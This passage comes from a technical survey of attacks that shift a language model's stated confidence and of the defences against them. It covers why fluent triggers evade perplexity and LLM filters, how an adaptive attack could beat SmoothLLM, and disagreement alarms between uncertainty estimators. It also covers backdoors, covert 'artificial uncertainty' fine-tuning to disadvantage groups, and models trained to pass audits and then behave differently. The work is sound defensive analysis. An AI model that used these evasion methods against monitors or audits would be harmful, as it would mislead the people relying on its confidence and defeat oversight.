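The LLM-Guard results are for Llama, and the GPT-4 filter results are for GPT-3.5. The caption of the paper's last set of figures names LLM-Guard, but the text attributes those figures to the GPT-4 filter.

The perplexity filter blocked more than half of the attacked prompts in only one of nine combinations. Against the random-word trigger, it blocked between 86% and 100%, because random words raise perplexity much more than fluent text does. Suppose a clean prompt has 300 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 2.0, which is a perplexity of 7.4. Adding twenty random words at 9.0 each raises the perplexity to 11.4. Adding a fluent trigger of 120 tokens at 2.2 each raises it only to 7.8, a change that the natural variation between questions easily hides.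 The filter had no false alarms, but only because Obadinma and Zhu set the perplexity limit to avoid them, and new clean prompts might exceed it.

LLM-Guard failed for a similar reason, because the trigger is fluent text rather than gibberish. It caught every attacked prompt in one combination, but the trigger had changed the confidence on only about 30 of the 200 questions there.

The GPT-4 filter's results are more surprising, since the published trigger openly mentions doubt and uncertainty. In three of the nine combinations, the filter blocked a larger share of clean prompts than of attacked ones. This is likely because the legitimate system prompt also covers uncertainty. For example, it includes the explanation that a confidence of 80% leaves a 20% chance of being wrong. The multi-step prompt, which deals with confidence at every step, had the two highest false-alarm rates. The filter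 asks GPT-4 a single yes-or-no question without examples, which gives it little help in telling the trigger from the legitimate prompt.

Even a weak filter can force an attacker to use subtler prompts. Obadinma and Zhu found that adding "Please provide a low confidence score" to the system prompt lowered GPT-3.5's direct confidence by 29 points, while the fluent trigger lowered it by 6 to 9 points with the same kind of prompt. They did not run the filters on the plain request, which should be much easier to catch.

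### Why rewriting a clean prompt changes confidence

Stated confidence depends heavily on the instructions about confidence and little on the question. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted a question's words one by one, mean confidence stayed within 15 points of its original value even with most of the question gone. Adding a plain request for a low score to the system prompt lowered Llama's stated confidence from 87% to 37%. Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM both rewrote the system prompt, the part of the text that affects confidence most.

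*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the same conclusion without involving an attacker. Its robustness score for verbal confidence averaged 0.986 across rewordings of the answer request and 0.913 across rewordings of the confidence request. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable, and Llama-3-8B falls in that range.

As a control, Obadinma and Zhu added 20 random words about confidence to the system prompt. This changed the stated confidence on 58% of questions for Llama and 39% for GPT-3.5, although the mean hardly moved. A defence that alters the prompt is therefore likely to change many individual scores.

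Two details of the set-up may add to the shift. First, the step-by-step system prompt has about 150 words and the published trigger about 100, so a paraphrase in under 200 words has to leave something out. It could drop part of the required answer format or the example confidence, which the model may use as a guide. Second, when the researchers' program found no confidence in a reply, it recorded the value of a random guess, which is 25% on four-option questions. A defence that damages the format instructions can therefore appear to lower confidence even if the model only changed how it wrote its answer. Obadinma and Zhu say missing scores are rare but do not report how often they occurred after a defence.

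Deliberately changing how the model was asked for its confidence did not help either. Obadinma and Zhu let the model answer first, then asked for a confidence in a separate prompt that did not say the answer was its own. Attacks on the question still lowered mean confidence by 8.6 points on Llama and 2.8 on GPT-3.5. When seven phrases from "Completely Certain" to "Very Uncertain" replaced percentages, mean confidence still fell by about 6 points on both models. The multi-step prompt gave less inflated confidence than the others, but it was generally the easiest to attack.

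### Limits of the tests

Some of the Llama results come from a model that was not answering sensibly. With the step-by-step prompt, Llama-3-8B judged only 44.3% of the clean film reviews correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. On TruthfulQA with the same prompt, the four attacks changed 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 100% of the right answers. These are 1/7, 2/7, 6/7 and 7/7, which suggests that only seven of 200 answers were right, when guessing would give about 50. The prompt or the program that read the answers may have failed, so the defence results for GPT-3.5 deserve more weight.

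The defences were tested only against a trigger in the system prompt. Nobody has tested them in this setting against altered questions, to which the medical system is most vulnerable. Correcting the spelling of a user's question, for instance, might undo the typing errors that one of the attacks introduces. Operators who wrote their own system prompt can detect every change by comparing it with a stored copy, which works better than any of the five defences. The defences therefore matter mainly for operators who take over prompts from others. Obadinma and Zhu give the example of an attacker who gains access to a customised assistant and hides a trigger in its instructions, affecting everyone who uses the assistant.

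The tests cover only attacks that aim to lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu say that attacks can also raise it, but by less, since the models already state high values and rarely go below 50%. That is true on average, but for a gate, the few wrong answers with low confidence are the ones that matter. An attack that lifts them above the threshold could be very harmful without changing the mean much.

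A change in mean confidence also does not show whether calibration got worse. An attack with synonyms and misspellings improved the ECE of Llama-3-70B's direct answers on TruthfulQA, where the model was overconfident, from 0.300 to 0.187. The random word edits raised the ECE of GPT-4o's step-by-step answers to MedMCQA from 0.097 to 0.229. Obadinma and Zhu report neither the ECE nor the accuracy after a defence. A paraphrase that lowers every confidence by ten points might improve an overconfident model's calibration, while one that also garbles the question format might reduce accuracy.

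### Newer models and adaptive attacks

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the defence tests on a model from 2026. Small edits may affect newer systems less. *JevAdvBench* (2026) attacks Jev, a model trained by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions, and finds that synonyms, distracting sentences and similar edits barely affect it. The benchmark also lets the attacker write the description of the situation Jev must decide on, and tests the confidence gate under attack. It compares each change with a noise floor, which is how much Jev's replies vary without an attack. The tests of paraphrasing and SmoothLLM would have benefited from the same comparison.

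A gate may also give some warning of an attack on the answer itself. The title of *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) sums up its finding for text classifiers. This warning is even weaker if the attacker also targets the confidence, as the triggers here do.

None of the five defences faced an adaptive attack. This matters little for those that failed anyway, but it leaves SmoothLLM's partial success in doubt. In the partial tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, smoothing failed on images once the attack took it into account. An attacker on text could run the same genetic search against SmoothLLM and select triggers by the averaged confidence. Each evaluation would take five model calls instead of one, or roughly 560,000 calls for a fluent trigger. The attacker would run this search once, while the operator would have to make five calls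 for every question.

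## Comparing several uncertainty estimates to detect manipulation

An operator who cannot stop an attacker from changing a model's confidence may still be able to detect the change. If an attack shifts one uncertainty estimate but not another, the two disagree more than usual, and the system can raise an alarm. This defence needs no retraining or certificate, and a second estimate may require only a few extra replies. It fails if the attack shifts both estimates together. It is unclear whether anyone has tested such an alarm against an attack on confidence, but several experiments provide evidence on how differently estimators behave.

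### A disagreement test and its threshold

Let $a$ be the token-probability confidence in an answer and $b$ its sampling-based confidence. The two can differ without an attack, for instance because $a$ is usually too high. The operator therefore uses clean questions to fit a function $f$ that predicts $b$ from $a$, and measures the disagreement as

$$D=|\,b-f(a)\,|$$

The test raises an alarm when $D$ is above a threshold $\tau$. To set $\tau$, the operator calculates $D$ for $m$ more clean questions and sorts the values from smallest to largest. If $F$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms, $\tau$ is the value in position $(m+1)(1-F)$, rounded up. With 999 questions and $F$ = 5%, this is the 950th value. A new clean question from the same source then causes an alarm with probability at most 5%, by the same argument as in conformal prediction. The operator does not need to know which answers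 are right, so the test can run before any answer goes out.

Suppose that $f(a)=a$ and $\tau$ = 0.30. A correct answer has a token-probability confidence of 0.92, and nine of ten sampled replies agree with it, so $D$ is 0.02. An attack that lowers the confidence to 0.55 raises $D$ to 0.35 and triggers an alarm. If the attack lowers it only to 0.61, $D$ is 0.29 and there is no alarm, but the answer still falls below the medical gate's threshold of 0.8. The test only limits how far an attacker can move one estimate away from the other undetected.

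The threshold cannot be very small, because sampling is noisy. If the true rate of agreement is 0.7, the agreement among ten replies has a standard deviation of 0.14, so two estimators with the same underlying confidence would still differ by more than 0.28 on about 5% of questions. With 100 replies, the 0.28 difference falls to 0.09, but each question needs ten times as many model calls.

An alarm also does not show which of the two estimates the attacker changed. Sending the answer to a reviewer stops an attack that raises confidence, but it helps an attacker who wants to flood the reviewers. With three estimators, the operator could trust the two that agree. Three pairwise tests with a 5% false alarm rate each can produce a total rate of up to 15%, so each test would need a limit of about 1.7% to keep the total at 5%.

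### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose that an attacker alters 1% of 10,000 queries, the test detects 80% of the attacks, and 5% of clean queries cause a false alarm. Of the 100 attacked queries, 80 cause an alarm. So do 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of attacked queries and $d$ the detection rate, the share of real alarms is

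$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)F}$$

Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of alarms that are real, which would be only 17% even if the test caught every attack. Reducing false alarms raises that share much more, but it requires a higher threshold, so the test misses more attacks. The table shows this trade-off for a test whose scores follow two normal curves with the same spread, one for clean queries and one for attacked queries.

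| Attacked queries | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 80% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1% | 1% | 56% | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 27% | 27 | 10 | 73% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 80% | 8 | 500 | 2% |
| 10% | 5% | 80% | 800 | 450 | 64% |

Counting alarms over many queries works better than judging each query alone. If one account sends 50 clean queries, the test raises 2.5 false alarms on average, and the chance of eight or more is about 0.3%. If all 50 are attacked, it raises about 40 on average. Counting works well for detecting a trigger hidden in a system prompt, because the trigger affects every query. It doesn't help against someone who attacks one important question, and an honest user with unusual questions may also cause many alarms.

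### A detector trained on three scores

*Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to such an alarm. Its attacker sits between the user and the model and adds text to the user's question. One attack adds an instruction to answer wrongly, another a false statement about the subject, and another an unrelated fact. These attacks aim to cause wrong answers, not to change the model's confidence.

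They tested seven models, from Phi-3.5-mini to GPT-4o, on three sets of factual questions, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without an attack. On average, the instruction made 55.3% of these answers wrong, the false statement 42.9% and the unrelated fact 26.3%.

The detector is a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It was trained to tell attacked from unattacked answers using the entropy of each answer's token probabilities, its perplexity and its mean token probability. The table shows the AUROC for each attack, averaged over the models. The last two columns are estimates that assume the scores of attacked and unattacked answers are normally distributed with equal spread, and that 1% of queries are attacked.

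| Attack | AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer wrongly | 0.948 | 74% | 13% |
| False statement | 0.867 | 47% | 9% |
| Unrelated fact | 0.890 | 54% | 10% |

Separate detectors for each attack are useful only if the operator knows which attack to expect. A single detector for all three attacks did worse. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that the attacks change uncertainty by such different amounts that the classifier finds no common pattern.

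The false statement hardly changed the average scores. On the HotpotQA question set, it cut Mistral 7B's accuracy to 52.3%, but the mean entropy was 0.33 with the attack and 0.34 without it. The model repeated the false statement with its usual confidence. The AUROC of 0.867 is surprisingly high for such an attack. The spread of the scores may have changed, which an average does not show, or information may have leaked from the test set. Fastowski and colleagues balanced their data with synthetic examples made from real ones, and they do not make clear whether they did this before or after setting the test answers aside.

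The results would probably be worse in practice, because the clean questions were all ones the model could answer. Real users also ask questions that are too hard for the model, and its uncertainty on these may look like an attack.

The detector mainly recognises unusual levels of uncertainty, because its three scores are computed from the same token probabilities and carry nearly the same information. The inverse of the perplexity is the geometric mean of these probabilities, and the third score is their arithmetic mean. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, both means are about 0.85, and for a one-token answer they are identical. An attacker who shifts the token probabilities therefore shifts all three scores. Fastowski and colleagues leave attackers who avoid spikes in uncertainty to future work.

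### Why the estimators must react differently

A good pair of estimators agrees closely on clean questions, so that the disagreement threshold for detection can be low, and disagrees under attack. These requirements conflict because estimators that use the same information agree closely but tend to shift together under attack, while estimators that use different information often disagree even without one.

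The table illustrates this with two confidences that each have a standard deviation of 0.2 on clean questions. Their difference has a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. The threshold allows 5% false alarms, and the attack moves the first estimate by 0.4. The figures assume normal distributions, which fit confidences only roughly.

| Pair | Correlation on clean questions | Threshold | Movement of the second estimate | Chance of an alarm |
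|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same information | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 15% |
| Different information | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0 | 39% |
| Ideal | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 | 99% |

Uncertainty estimators with different names may all depend on the model's stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares verbal confidence with a token-probability version, which reads the probabilities of the digits in the stated confidence, and a self-consistency version, which averages the confidences stated in the replies that give the most common answer. One fine-tuning method improved all three. On unfamiliar questions, it lowered the Brier score of the token-probability version from 0.312 to 0.228 and the ECE of the self-consistency version from 0.305 to 0.182. An attacker who changes the stated confidence could probably shift all three as well.

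Token-probability and sampling-based confidence can also move together. In Zeng, Jin and colleagues' backdoor illustration, the trigger lowers the probability of a one-letter answer from 0.93 to 0.27. If the operator samples answers at the model's own probabilities, about 93% choose that letter before the attack and about 27% after it. Both estimates fall by about the same amount, so the disagreement test detects nothing.

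Verbal confidence is often less closely related to the other estimates. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes of hidden states that reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where verbal confidence was close to chance. It also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that models represent calibration and stated confidence along unrelated directions in their hidden states. An attack may make verbal confidence disagree with another estimate, but the two already disagree so often that the operator would need a high threshold for flagging manipulation.

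### One prompt against 19 estimators

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether one added prompt could harm many uncertainty estimators at once. They used Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Of their 19 estimators, seven use token probabilities, seven compare the meaning of repeated replies, three use the model's internal states (available only for Llama), and two ask the model to judge its own answer.

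For Llama, the added prompt told the model to sound confident. For GPT-4o-mini, the same prompt was then improved automatically over 15 rounds on 150 questions. Each round measured the damage to three estimators: the average log-probability of the tokens and two measures of agreement between replies.

Bakman and colleagues scored the estimators by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much accuracy improves when the system rejects the most uncertain answers first. It runs from 0 for random rejection to 1 for perfect rejection. The added prompt lowered the PRR on several datasets. On GPT-4o-mini, the PRR fell most for estimators based on token probabilities and less for those that compare replies. The paper shows the size of the drops only in graphs.

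This is some evidence for pairing a token-probability estimator with one that compares replies. The result is also notable because the search for the GPT-4o-mini prompt had tried to damage two estimators that compare replies. But a 15-round search is a weak attack. A PRR also describes the ranking of a whole set of answers, so it does not show how far the two confidences moved on one question, which is what a disagreement test measures.

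Ordinary changes to the input did less harm. One or two typing errors per question had little effect on most estimators, and earlier conversation clearly harmed only one, which uses attention scores. An alarm might therefore tolerate typing errors, though the experiment did not measure disagreement between estimators.

Bakman and colleagues chose thresholds to catch a given share of wrong answers on one dataset, then measured the share those thresholds caught on another. The table shows the average gap between the two shares for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA.

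| Estimator | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Threshold set on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.103 |
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings among replies) | 0.035 | 0.073 |
| Agreement between replies (degree matrix) | 0.041 | 0.169 |
| Model judges its answer true or false | 0.035 | 0.255 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.172 | 0.280 |

A disagreement threshold depends on two estimators, so it may drift even more than a threshold on one. If the false-alarm rate in the earlier example rose from 5% to 15% because users began to ask different questions, only 5% of the alarms would be real. The relationship between an estimator and hallucination can even reverse between tasks. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), perplexity had an AUROC of 0.64 on PreciseWikiQA but 0.44, worse than chance, on RAGTruth.

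Bakman and colleagues also combined the 19 estimators. On TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini, averaging the scores after putting them on a common scale raised the PRR from 0.77 for the best single estimator to 0.83. This improvement implies that the estimators' errors differ somewhat, but it is modest, and the comparison did not include an attack.

### Reasoning models that repeat their answers

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may make the comparison harder. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) compares estimators that need only the model's replies, testing gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on three sets of questions. The baseline estimates confidence by sampling ten replies to the same question. One alternative asks a separate copy of the model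 to rate the answer, and the other rephrases the question before each reply.

The 36 comparisons covered every combination of four models, three datasets and three measures of calibration: ECE, the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes especially heavily. Verbal confidence was never significantly better than the baseline. Rephrasing was significantly better in three comparisons and significantly worse in three.

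Biéchy and colleagues think that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, makes it repeat the same answer too consistently. They describe the trained model's probability of a chain of reasoning $t$ as

$$\pi_\beta(t)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\,e^{R(t)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how close the trained model must stay to the original. Suppose that two answers had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 before training, and the first earns one more unit of reward. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to 0.92. With $\beta$ = 1, it rises only to 0.80. They prove that a moderate increase in $\beta$ lowers the ECE of a model that is overconfident after aggressive training, if the number of samples is large enough.

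An operator cannot change $\beta$ after training, so the J4U estimator is meant to produce a similar effect through the prompt. It uses jailbreak techniques to change the form of harmless questions, then measures how much the replies agree. The table shows the average change from the baseline, with negative values indicating improvement.

| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood | Significant improvements out of 36 |
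|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | +8.6% | +3.5% | +5.0% | 0 |
| Rephrased questions | −3.1% | +2.0% | −2.0% | 3 |
| J4U, question restructured | −15.8% | −4.4% | −14.4% | 12 |
| J4U, formatting changed | −13.8% | −4.8% | −14.5% | 18 |

The two versions of J4U raised the entropy of the answers by 65% and 48% on average without significantly reducing accuracy. This fits the theory but does not prove that the prompts act like a larger $\beta$, because added randomness could also raise entropy. As a check, Biéchy and colleagues tested J4U on mathematics questions that the models answered with about 95% accuracy, and it did not significantly worsen accuracy or ECE.

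Two estimators can have equal ECEs and still disagree on individual answers, so these results do not show that the older estimators give the same confidence for the same question. The lack of variation is a more direct problem for a disagreement test. If all ten replies agree on nearly every question, $b$ is 1 whatever $a$ is, and so is the fitted $f(a)$. $D$ then stays at zero however far the attacker moves the token probabilities, unless the replies begin to differ. More varied replies might make $b$ useful again, but Biéchy and colleagues did not test J4U under an attack on confidence. They also note that model providers may block the prompt changes J4U relies on.

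### Perturbing the model's attention

We can also get a second estimate by disturbing the model itself and checking whether its answer changes. A transformer reads context through many attention heads, each of which picks out information from earlier tokens. In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) randomly switch off an average of 15% of the heads in one layer and repeat this 40 times for the same answer. If the prediction depends on only a few heads, the 40 predictions disagree.

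Their method, ASMI, measures this disagreement by mutual information. For each token, this is the entropy $H$ of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions $p^{(s)}$:

$$\mathrm{MI}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}H\bigl(p^{(s)}\bigr)$$

Suppose one version gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each token, with an entropy of 0.69. Each version has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. If both versions gave 0.5 and 0.5, the mutual information would be zero, because both would be uncertain in the same way. The main version of ASMI also reduces the score when the competing tokens have similar meanings, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

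On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, the mutual information had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with ordinary entropy. To test whether ASMI added anything to token probability and entropy, Kim and colleagues removed the part of the score that those two measures could predict. On datasets with supplied text, the remainder still identified wrong answers better than chance in five of six cases, but with AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.60. On TriviaQA, where the model had to answer from memory, the AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.51.

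The small extra signal matters most among confident answers. Kim and colleagues took the half of answers with the highest token-probability confidence and rejected half of those using either ASMI or entropy. The table shows the share of wrong answers for Qwen3-4B.

| Dataset | Before rejection | After rejection by ASMI | After rejection by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA (supplied text) | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
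| CoQA (supplied text) | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA (from memory) | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

An attacker who raises the token probability of a wrong answer might leave that answer unstable when attention heads are missing, in which case ASMI could help reveal the attack. This is a guess, since Kim and colleagues did not test any attacks. ASMI also needs access to the model's internals, and CORVUS (January 2026) found that an attacker can mislead detectors that read internal signals.

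### Errors that one model cannot reveal

All uncertainty estimates from one model may miss the same errors. Semantic entropy groups several replies by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested it on long answers in which a first false claim was followed directly by others. Across four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later false claims than on the first, although there were nearly four times as many later ones (10,900 against 2,858). For the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167.

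Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model treats its own false claim as settled and continues with confidence. Let $p_M$ be the model's distribution over the next token, $p_O$ that of a stronger reference model, and $\delta$ the difference between their log-probabilities. For a token drawn from $p_M$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=\mathrm{KL}(p_M\,\|\,p_O)^2+\mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The model's entropy is only one part of the first term, and the second term depends on the reference model as well. A model that gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33, whether the reference model gives them the same probabilities or the reverse. Chakrabarti concludes that a detector with access only to replies needs some outside reference.

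Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy only on English long-form answers, did not fully compare detectors, and used a Claude model with web search to label the claims. The study also had no attacker. But its result matches that of Fastowski and colleagues, who found that a model's uncertainty hardly rose when it was given planted false statements, because it accepted them. Comparing two uncertainty estimates from that model would not reveal the error if both reflected the same misplaced confidence.

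A second model can serve as the outside reference. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds how much several models' answers differ in meaning to how much one model's replies vary. Across many models and datasets, the combination did better than agreement among one model's replies alone. It can underestimate uncertainty if the models have similar designs or shared training data, because they may then make the same mistakes.

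How much a second model helps detect an attack depends on where the attacker acts. A backdoor in one model's weights should not affect an independently trained model, so the two models' confidences should diverge. An altered question, however, reaches both models. In image experiments by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, even an attack prepared only against the answering model made the second model worse at judging the answers.

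## Proving that a provider has not lowered its model's confidence on purpose

Comparing estimates can expose an outside attacker, but not a company that runs the model and reports all the estimates itself. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn certain people away. Open rejections could attract a regulator, so the lender trains its model to be unsure about these applicants, which the paper calls artificial uncertainty, and sends every unsure case to a slow review with extra demands. The model's predictions stay the same, so checking its accuracy does not reveal the manipulation. A chapter of Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), covers the same work.

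### Any confidence for a chosen group

Rabanser and colleagues prove that an owner can make a neural network artificially uncertain about chosen inputs without changing its outputs for any others. The owner picks a range for one or more input features, such as an age under 35 and a credit score below 600. They can then build a network that shifts the raw scores of everyone within these ranges by fixed amounts they choose and matches the original network's outputs for everyone else.

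For example, raw scores of 3 for "will repay" and 0 for "will default" give a confidence of 0.95. Adding 2.5 to the second score lowers the confidence to 0.62, but the prediction is still "will repay". Everyone in the group gets the same shift, however, so the prediction for an applicant with scores of 2 and 0 would change to "will default". An owner who wants to keep every prediction has to choose the shift carefully.

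A proof that the provider ran its network correctly does not rule out artificial uncertainty, because a network altered to be less confident can also be run correctly. The certified calibration error does not help either, because it covers only changes to the inputs. A proof that the provider trained the network honestly could help, but Rabanser and colleagues considered such proofs infeasible except for simple models.

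For their experiments they used a fine-tuning method called Mirage. Outside the chosen group, it trains the model as usual. Inside the group, it pushes the probabilities toward a nearly uniform target that favours the right label. With $C$ labels, the right label's target probability is

$$\varepsilon+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.15, the target confidence is 0.43 for three labels and 0.19 for 20. Zeng, Jin and colleagues used a similar target for their backdoor in language models, which an outside attacker activates with a trigger. Here, whether the model lowers its confidence depends on who the applicant is.

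### How the manipulation shows in a reliability table

A reliability table lists each confidence bin used to compute the ECE. The example below uses 1,000 four-option medical questions and a model that is perfectly calibrated at first. The provider then lowers the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 on 60 questions about dialysis patients, 57 of which the model answers correctly.

| Mean confidence of the bin | Questions, honest | Right, honest | Questions, manipulated | Right, manipulated | Gap, manipulated |
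|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80 | 20 (25%) | 80 | 20 (25%) | 0 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 22 (55%) | 100 | 79 (79%) | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 180 | 135 (75%) | 180 | 135 (75%) | 0 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 255 (85%) | 300 | 255 (85%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 380 (95%) | 340 | 323 (95%) | 0 |

Overall accuracy is 81.2% in both cases, but the model's confidence on all 60 dialysis questions is now below the medical gate's threshold of 0.8. The manipulation is visible in the 0.55 bin, where the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. The expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.024 because this bin contains a tenth of the questions.

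A gap like this does not prove intent, since models can be badly calibrated for innocent reasons. Rabanser and colleagues say that a failed audit should lead to further investigation.

### How Confidential Guardian proves calibration

An auditor could calculate this table directly if the company handed over its model, but companies want to keep their models secret. If the company calculated the table itself, it could invent the confidences. Confidential Guardian solves this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing the model. The audit has five steps:

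1. The auditor provides a reference dataset of inputs with known answers.
2. The company commits to its model. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because it hides the contents and the company cannot swap them later.
3. For each reference input, the company proves that the committed model produced the probabilities it uses in the audit. The auditor does not see them.
4. The company proves that it put each answer in the right bin, and adds up the answers, the confidences and the right answers in each bin.
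5. The company proves whether the gap between accuracy and mean confidence is below a public threshold $\alpha$ in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

To stop the company from changing any hidden number $x$ during the proof, the auditor holds two secret numbers for it, $K$ and $\Delta$, and the company holds a tag $M=K+\Delta x$. If $K$ = 20, $\Delta$ = 7 and $x$ = 3, the tag is 41. To replace the 3 with a 4, the company would need the tag 48, which it cannot calculate without knowing $\Delta$. Real systems draw the secrets from a range so large that the company has almost no chance of guessing them.

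Adding the tags of two numbers gives a valid tag for their sum, so sums take little work to prove. The calibration measure consists mostly of sums, so most of the work probably goes into proving the model's probabilities in step 3.

Passing the audit certifies only the committed model. To show customers that the confidence values they receive come from that model, the company must also prove each answer against the same commitment.

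### Results on five classifiers

Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on five datasets and chose a group to disadvantage in each:

- **Gaussian:** artificial points in three classes, with one small area as the target.
- **CIFAR-100:** photographs sorted into 20 categories, with willow trees as the target.
- **UTKFace:** photographs of faces sorted into 12 age groups, with white men as the target.
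- **Credit:** loans that people may or may not repay. The target group is applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who want a home improvement loan.
- **Adult:** people who may or may not earn more than $50,000. The target group is married people in professional jobs.

Mirage changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on every dataset. The table shows its effect on calibration, and the last column gives the gap in the confidence bin that Mirage targets.

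| Dataset | Share of data in the target group | ECE, honest | ECE, manipulated | Gap in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5.31% | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.372 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 |
| UTKFace | 22.92% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Credit | 2.16% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Adult | 8.39% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 |

Manipulation at least doubled the ECE on every dataset, but no single threshold separates the honest models from the manipulated ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a tolerance for the ECE of about 0.01 to 0.03. At 0.03, the manipulated Credit and Adult models would pass, while the honest Gaussian, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace models would fail. The protocol checks each bin instead, which catches the two manipulated models at 0.03. The three honest models still fail, because the largest gap in any bin is never smaller than the ECE. An auditor therefore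 has to set the tolerance $\alpha$ separately for each task, after measuring how well calibrated honest models are.

The CIFAR-100 result probably overstates how easy a careful attack would be to detect. Willows make up 1% of the images, and changing the confidence of 1% of the answers can raise the ECE by at most 0.02, since each answer affects only the bin it leaves and the bin it joins. The ECE rose by 0.116, so the fine-tuning must also have changed the confidence on many other images. A provider that changed the confidence only on willows would raise the ECE much less, although the gap in one bin could still be large.

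Milder manipulation is harder to detect. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.80, the ECE on CIFAR-100 was 0.068, almost the same as for the honest model. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a mild attack is also less useful to the provider, because the lowered confidences overlap more with ordinary ones. But the provider may only need to push confidence below a gate's threshold. With four options, $\varepsilon$ = 0.70 gives a target confidence of 0.775, which already fails the medical gate. If the model answers 90% of the targeted questions correctly, the gap between accuracy and confidence is at most about 0.125.

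### When the reference data miss the group

The audit cannot detect a gap in a group that the reference data leave out. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by removing more and more of the target group from the reference data, and detection became less reliable on every dataset. When they removed the whole group, the model still appeared slightly underconfident, probably because Mirage had also lowered the confidence of similar inputs just outside the group. Rabanser and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in graphs.

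In the medical example, the signal weakens quickly. The last column gives the standard deviation of the gap that chance alone would produce in a bin of that size.

| Dialysis questions in the reference set | Questions in the 0.55 bin | Gap | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0.08 |

With ten dialysis questions, chance would often produce a gap about this large. Chance affects honest models too, and a perfectly calibrated model with 40 answers in this bin would show a gap above a threshold of 0.03 more than half the time. Measuring the bin's accuracy to within 0.03 with 95% probability takes about 1,060 answers in that bin alone.

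Even full coverage is not enough if the provider offsets lowered confidence on some questions by raising it on others. In the example, the provider could also raise the confidence on the 80 hardest questions from 0.25 to 0.55. The 0.55 bin would then hold 180 questions, 99 of them answered correctly, which is 55%. Every gap would be zero and the model would pass, although the reference set contains all 60 dialysis questions. The hard questions would still fail the gate, so the change would not release more wrong answers. Mirage does not attempt this offsetting. To catch it, the auditor would need a separate reliability table for each group that the provider might want to disadvantage, with enough reference data for each.

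The provider may also know the reference data in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) showed that a provider can use this knowledge to train a model that passes an audit and then behaves differently. One model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and under 30% accurate on new data from the same source. The paper found six of nine published audit schemes at least partly vulnerable.

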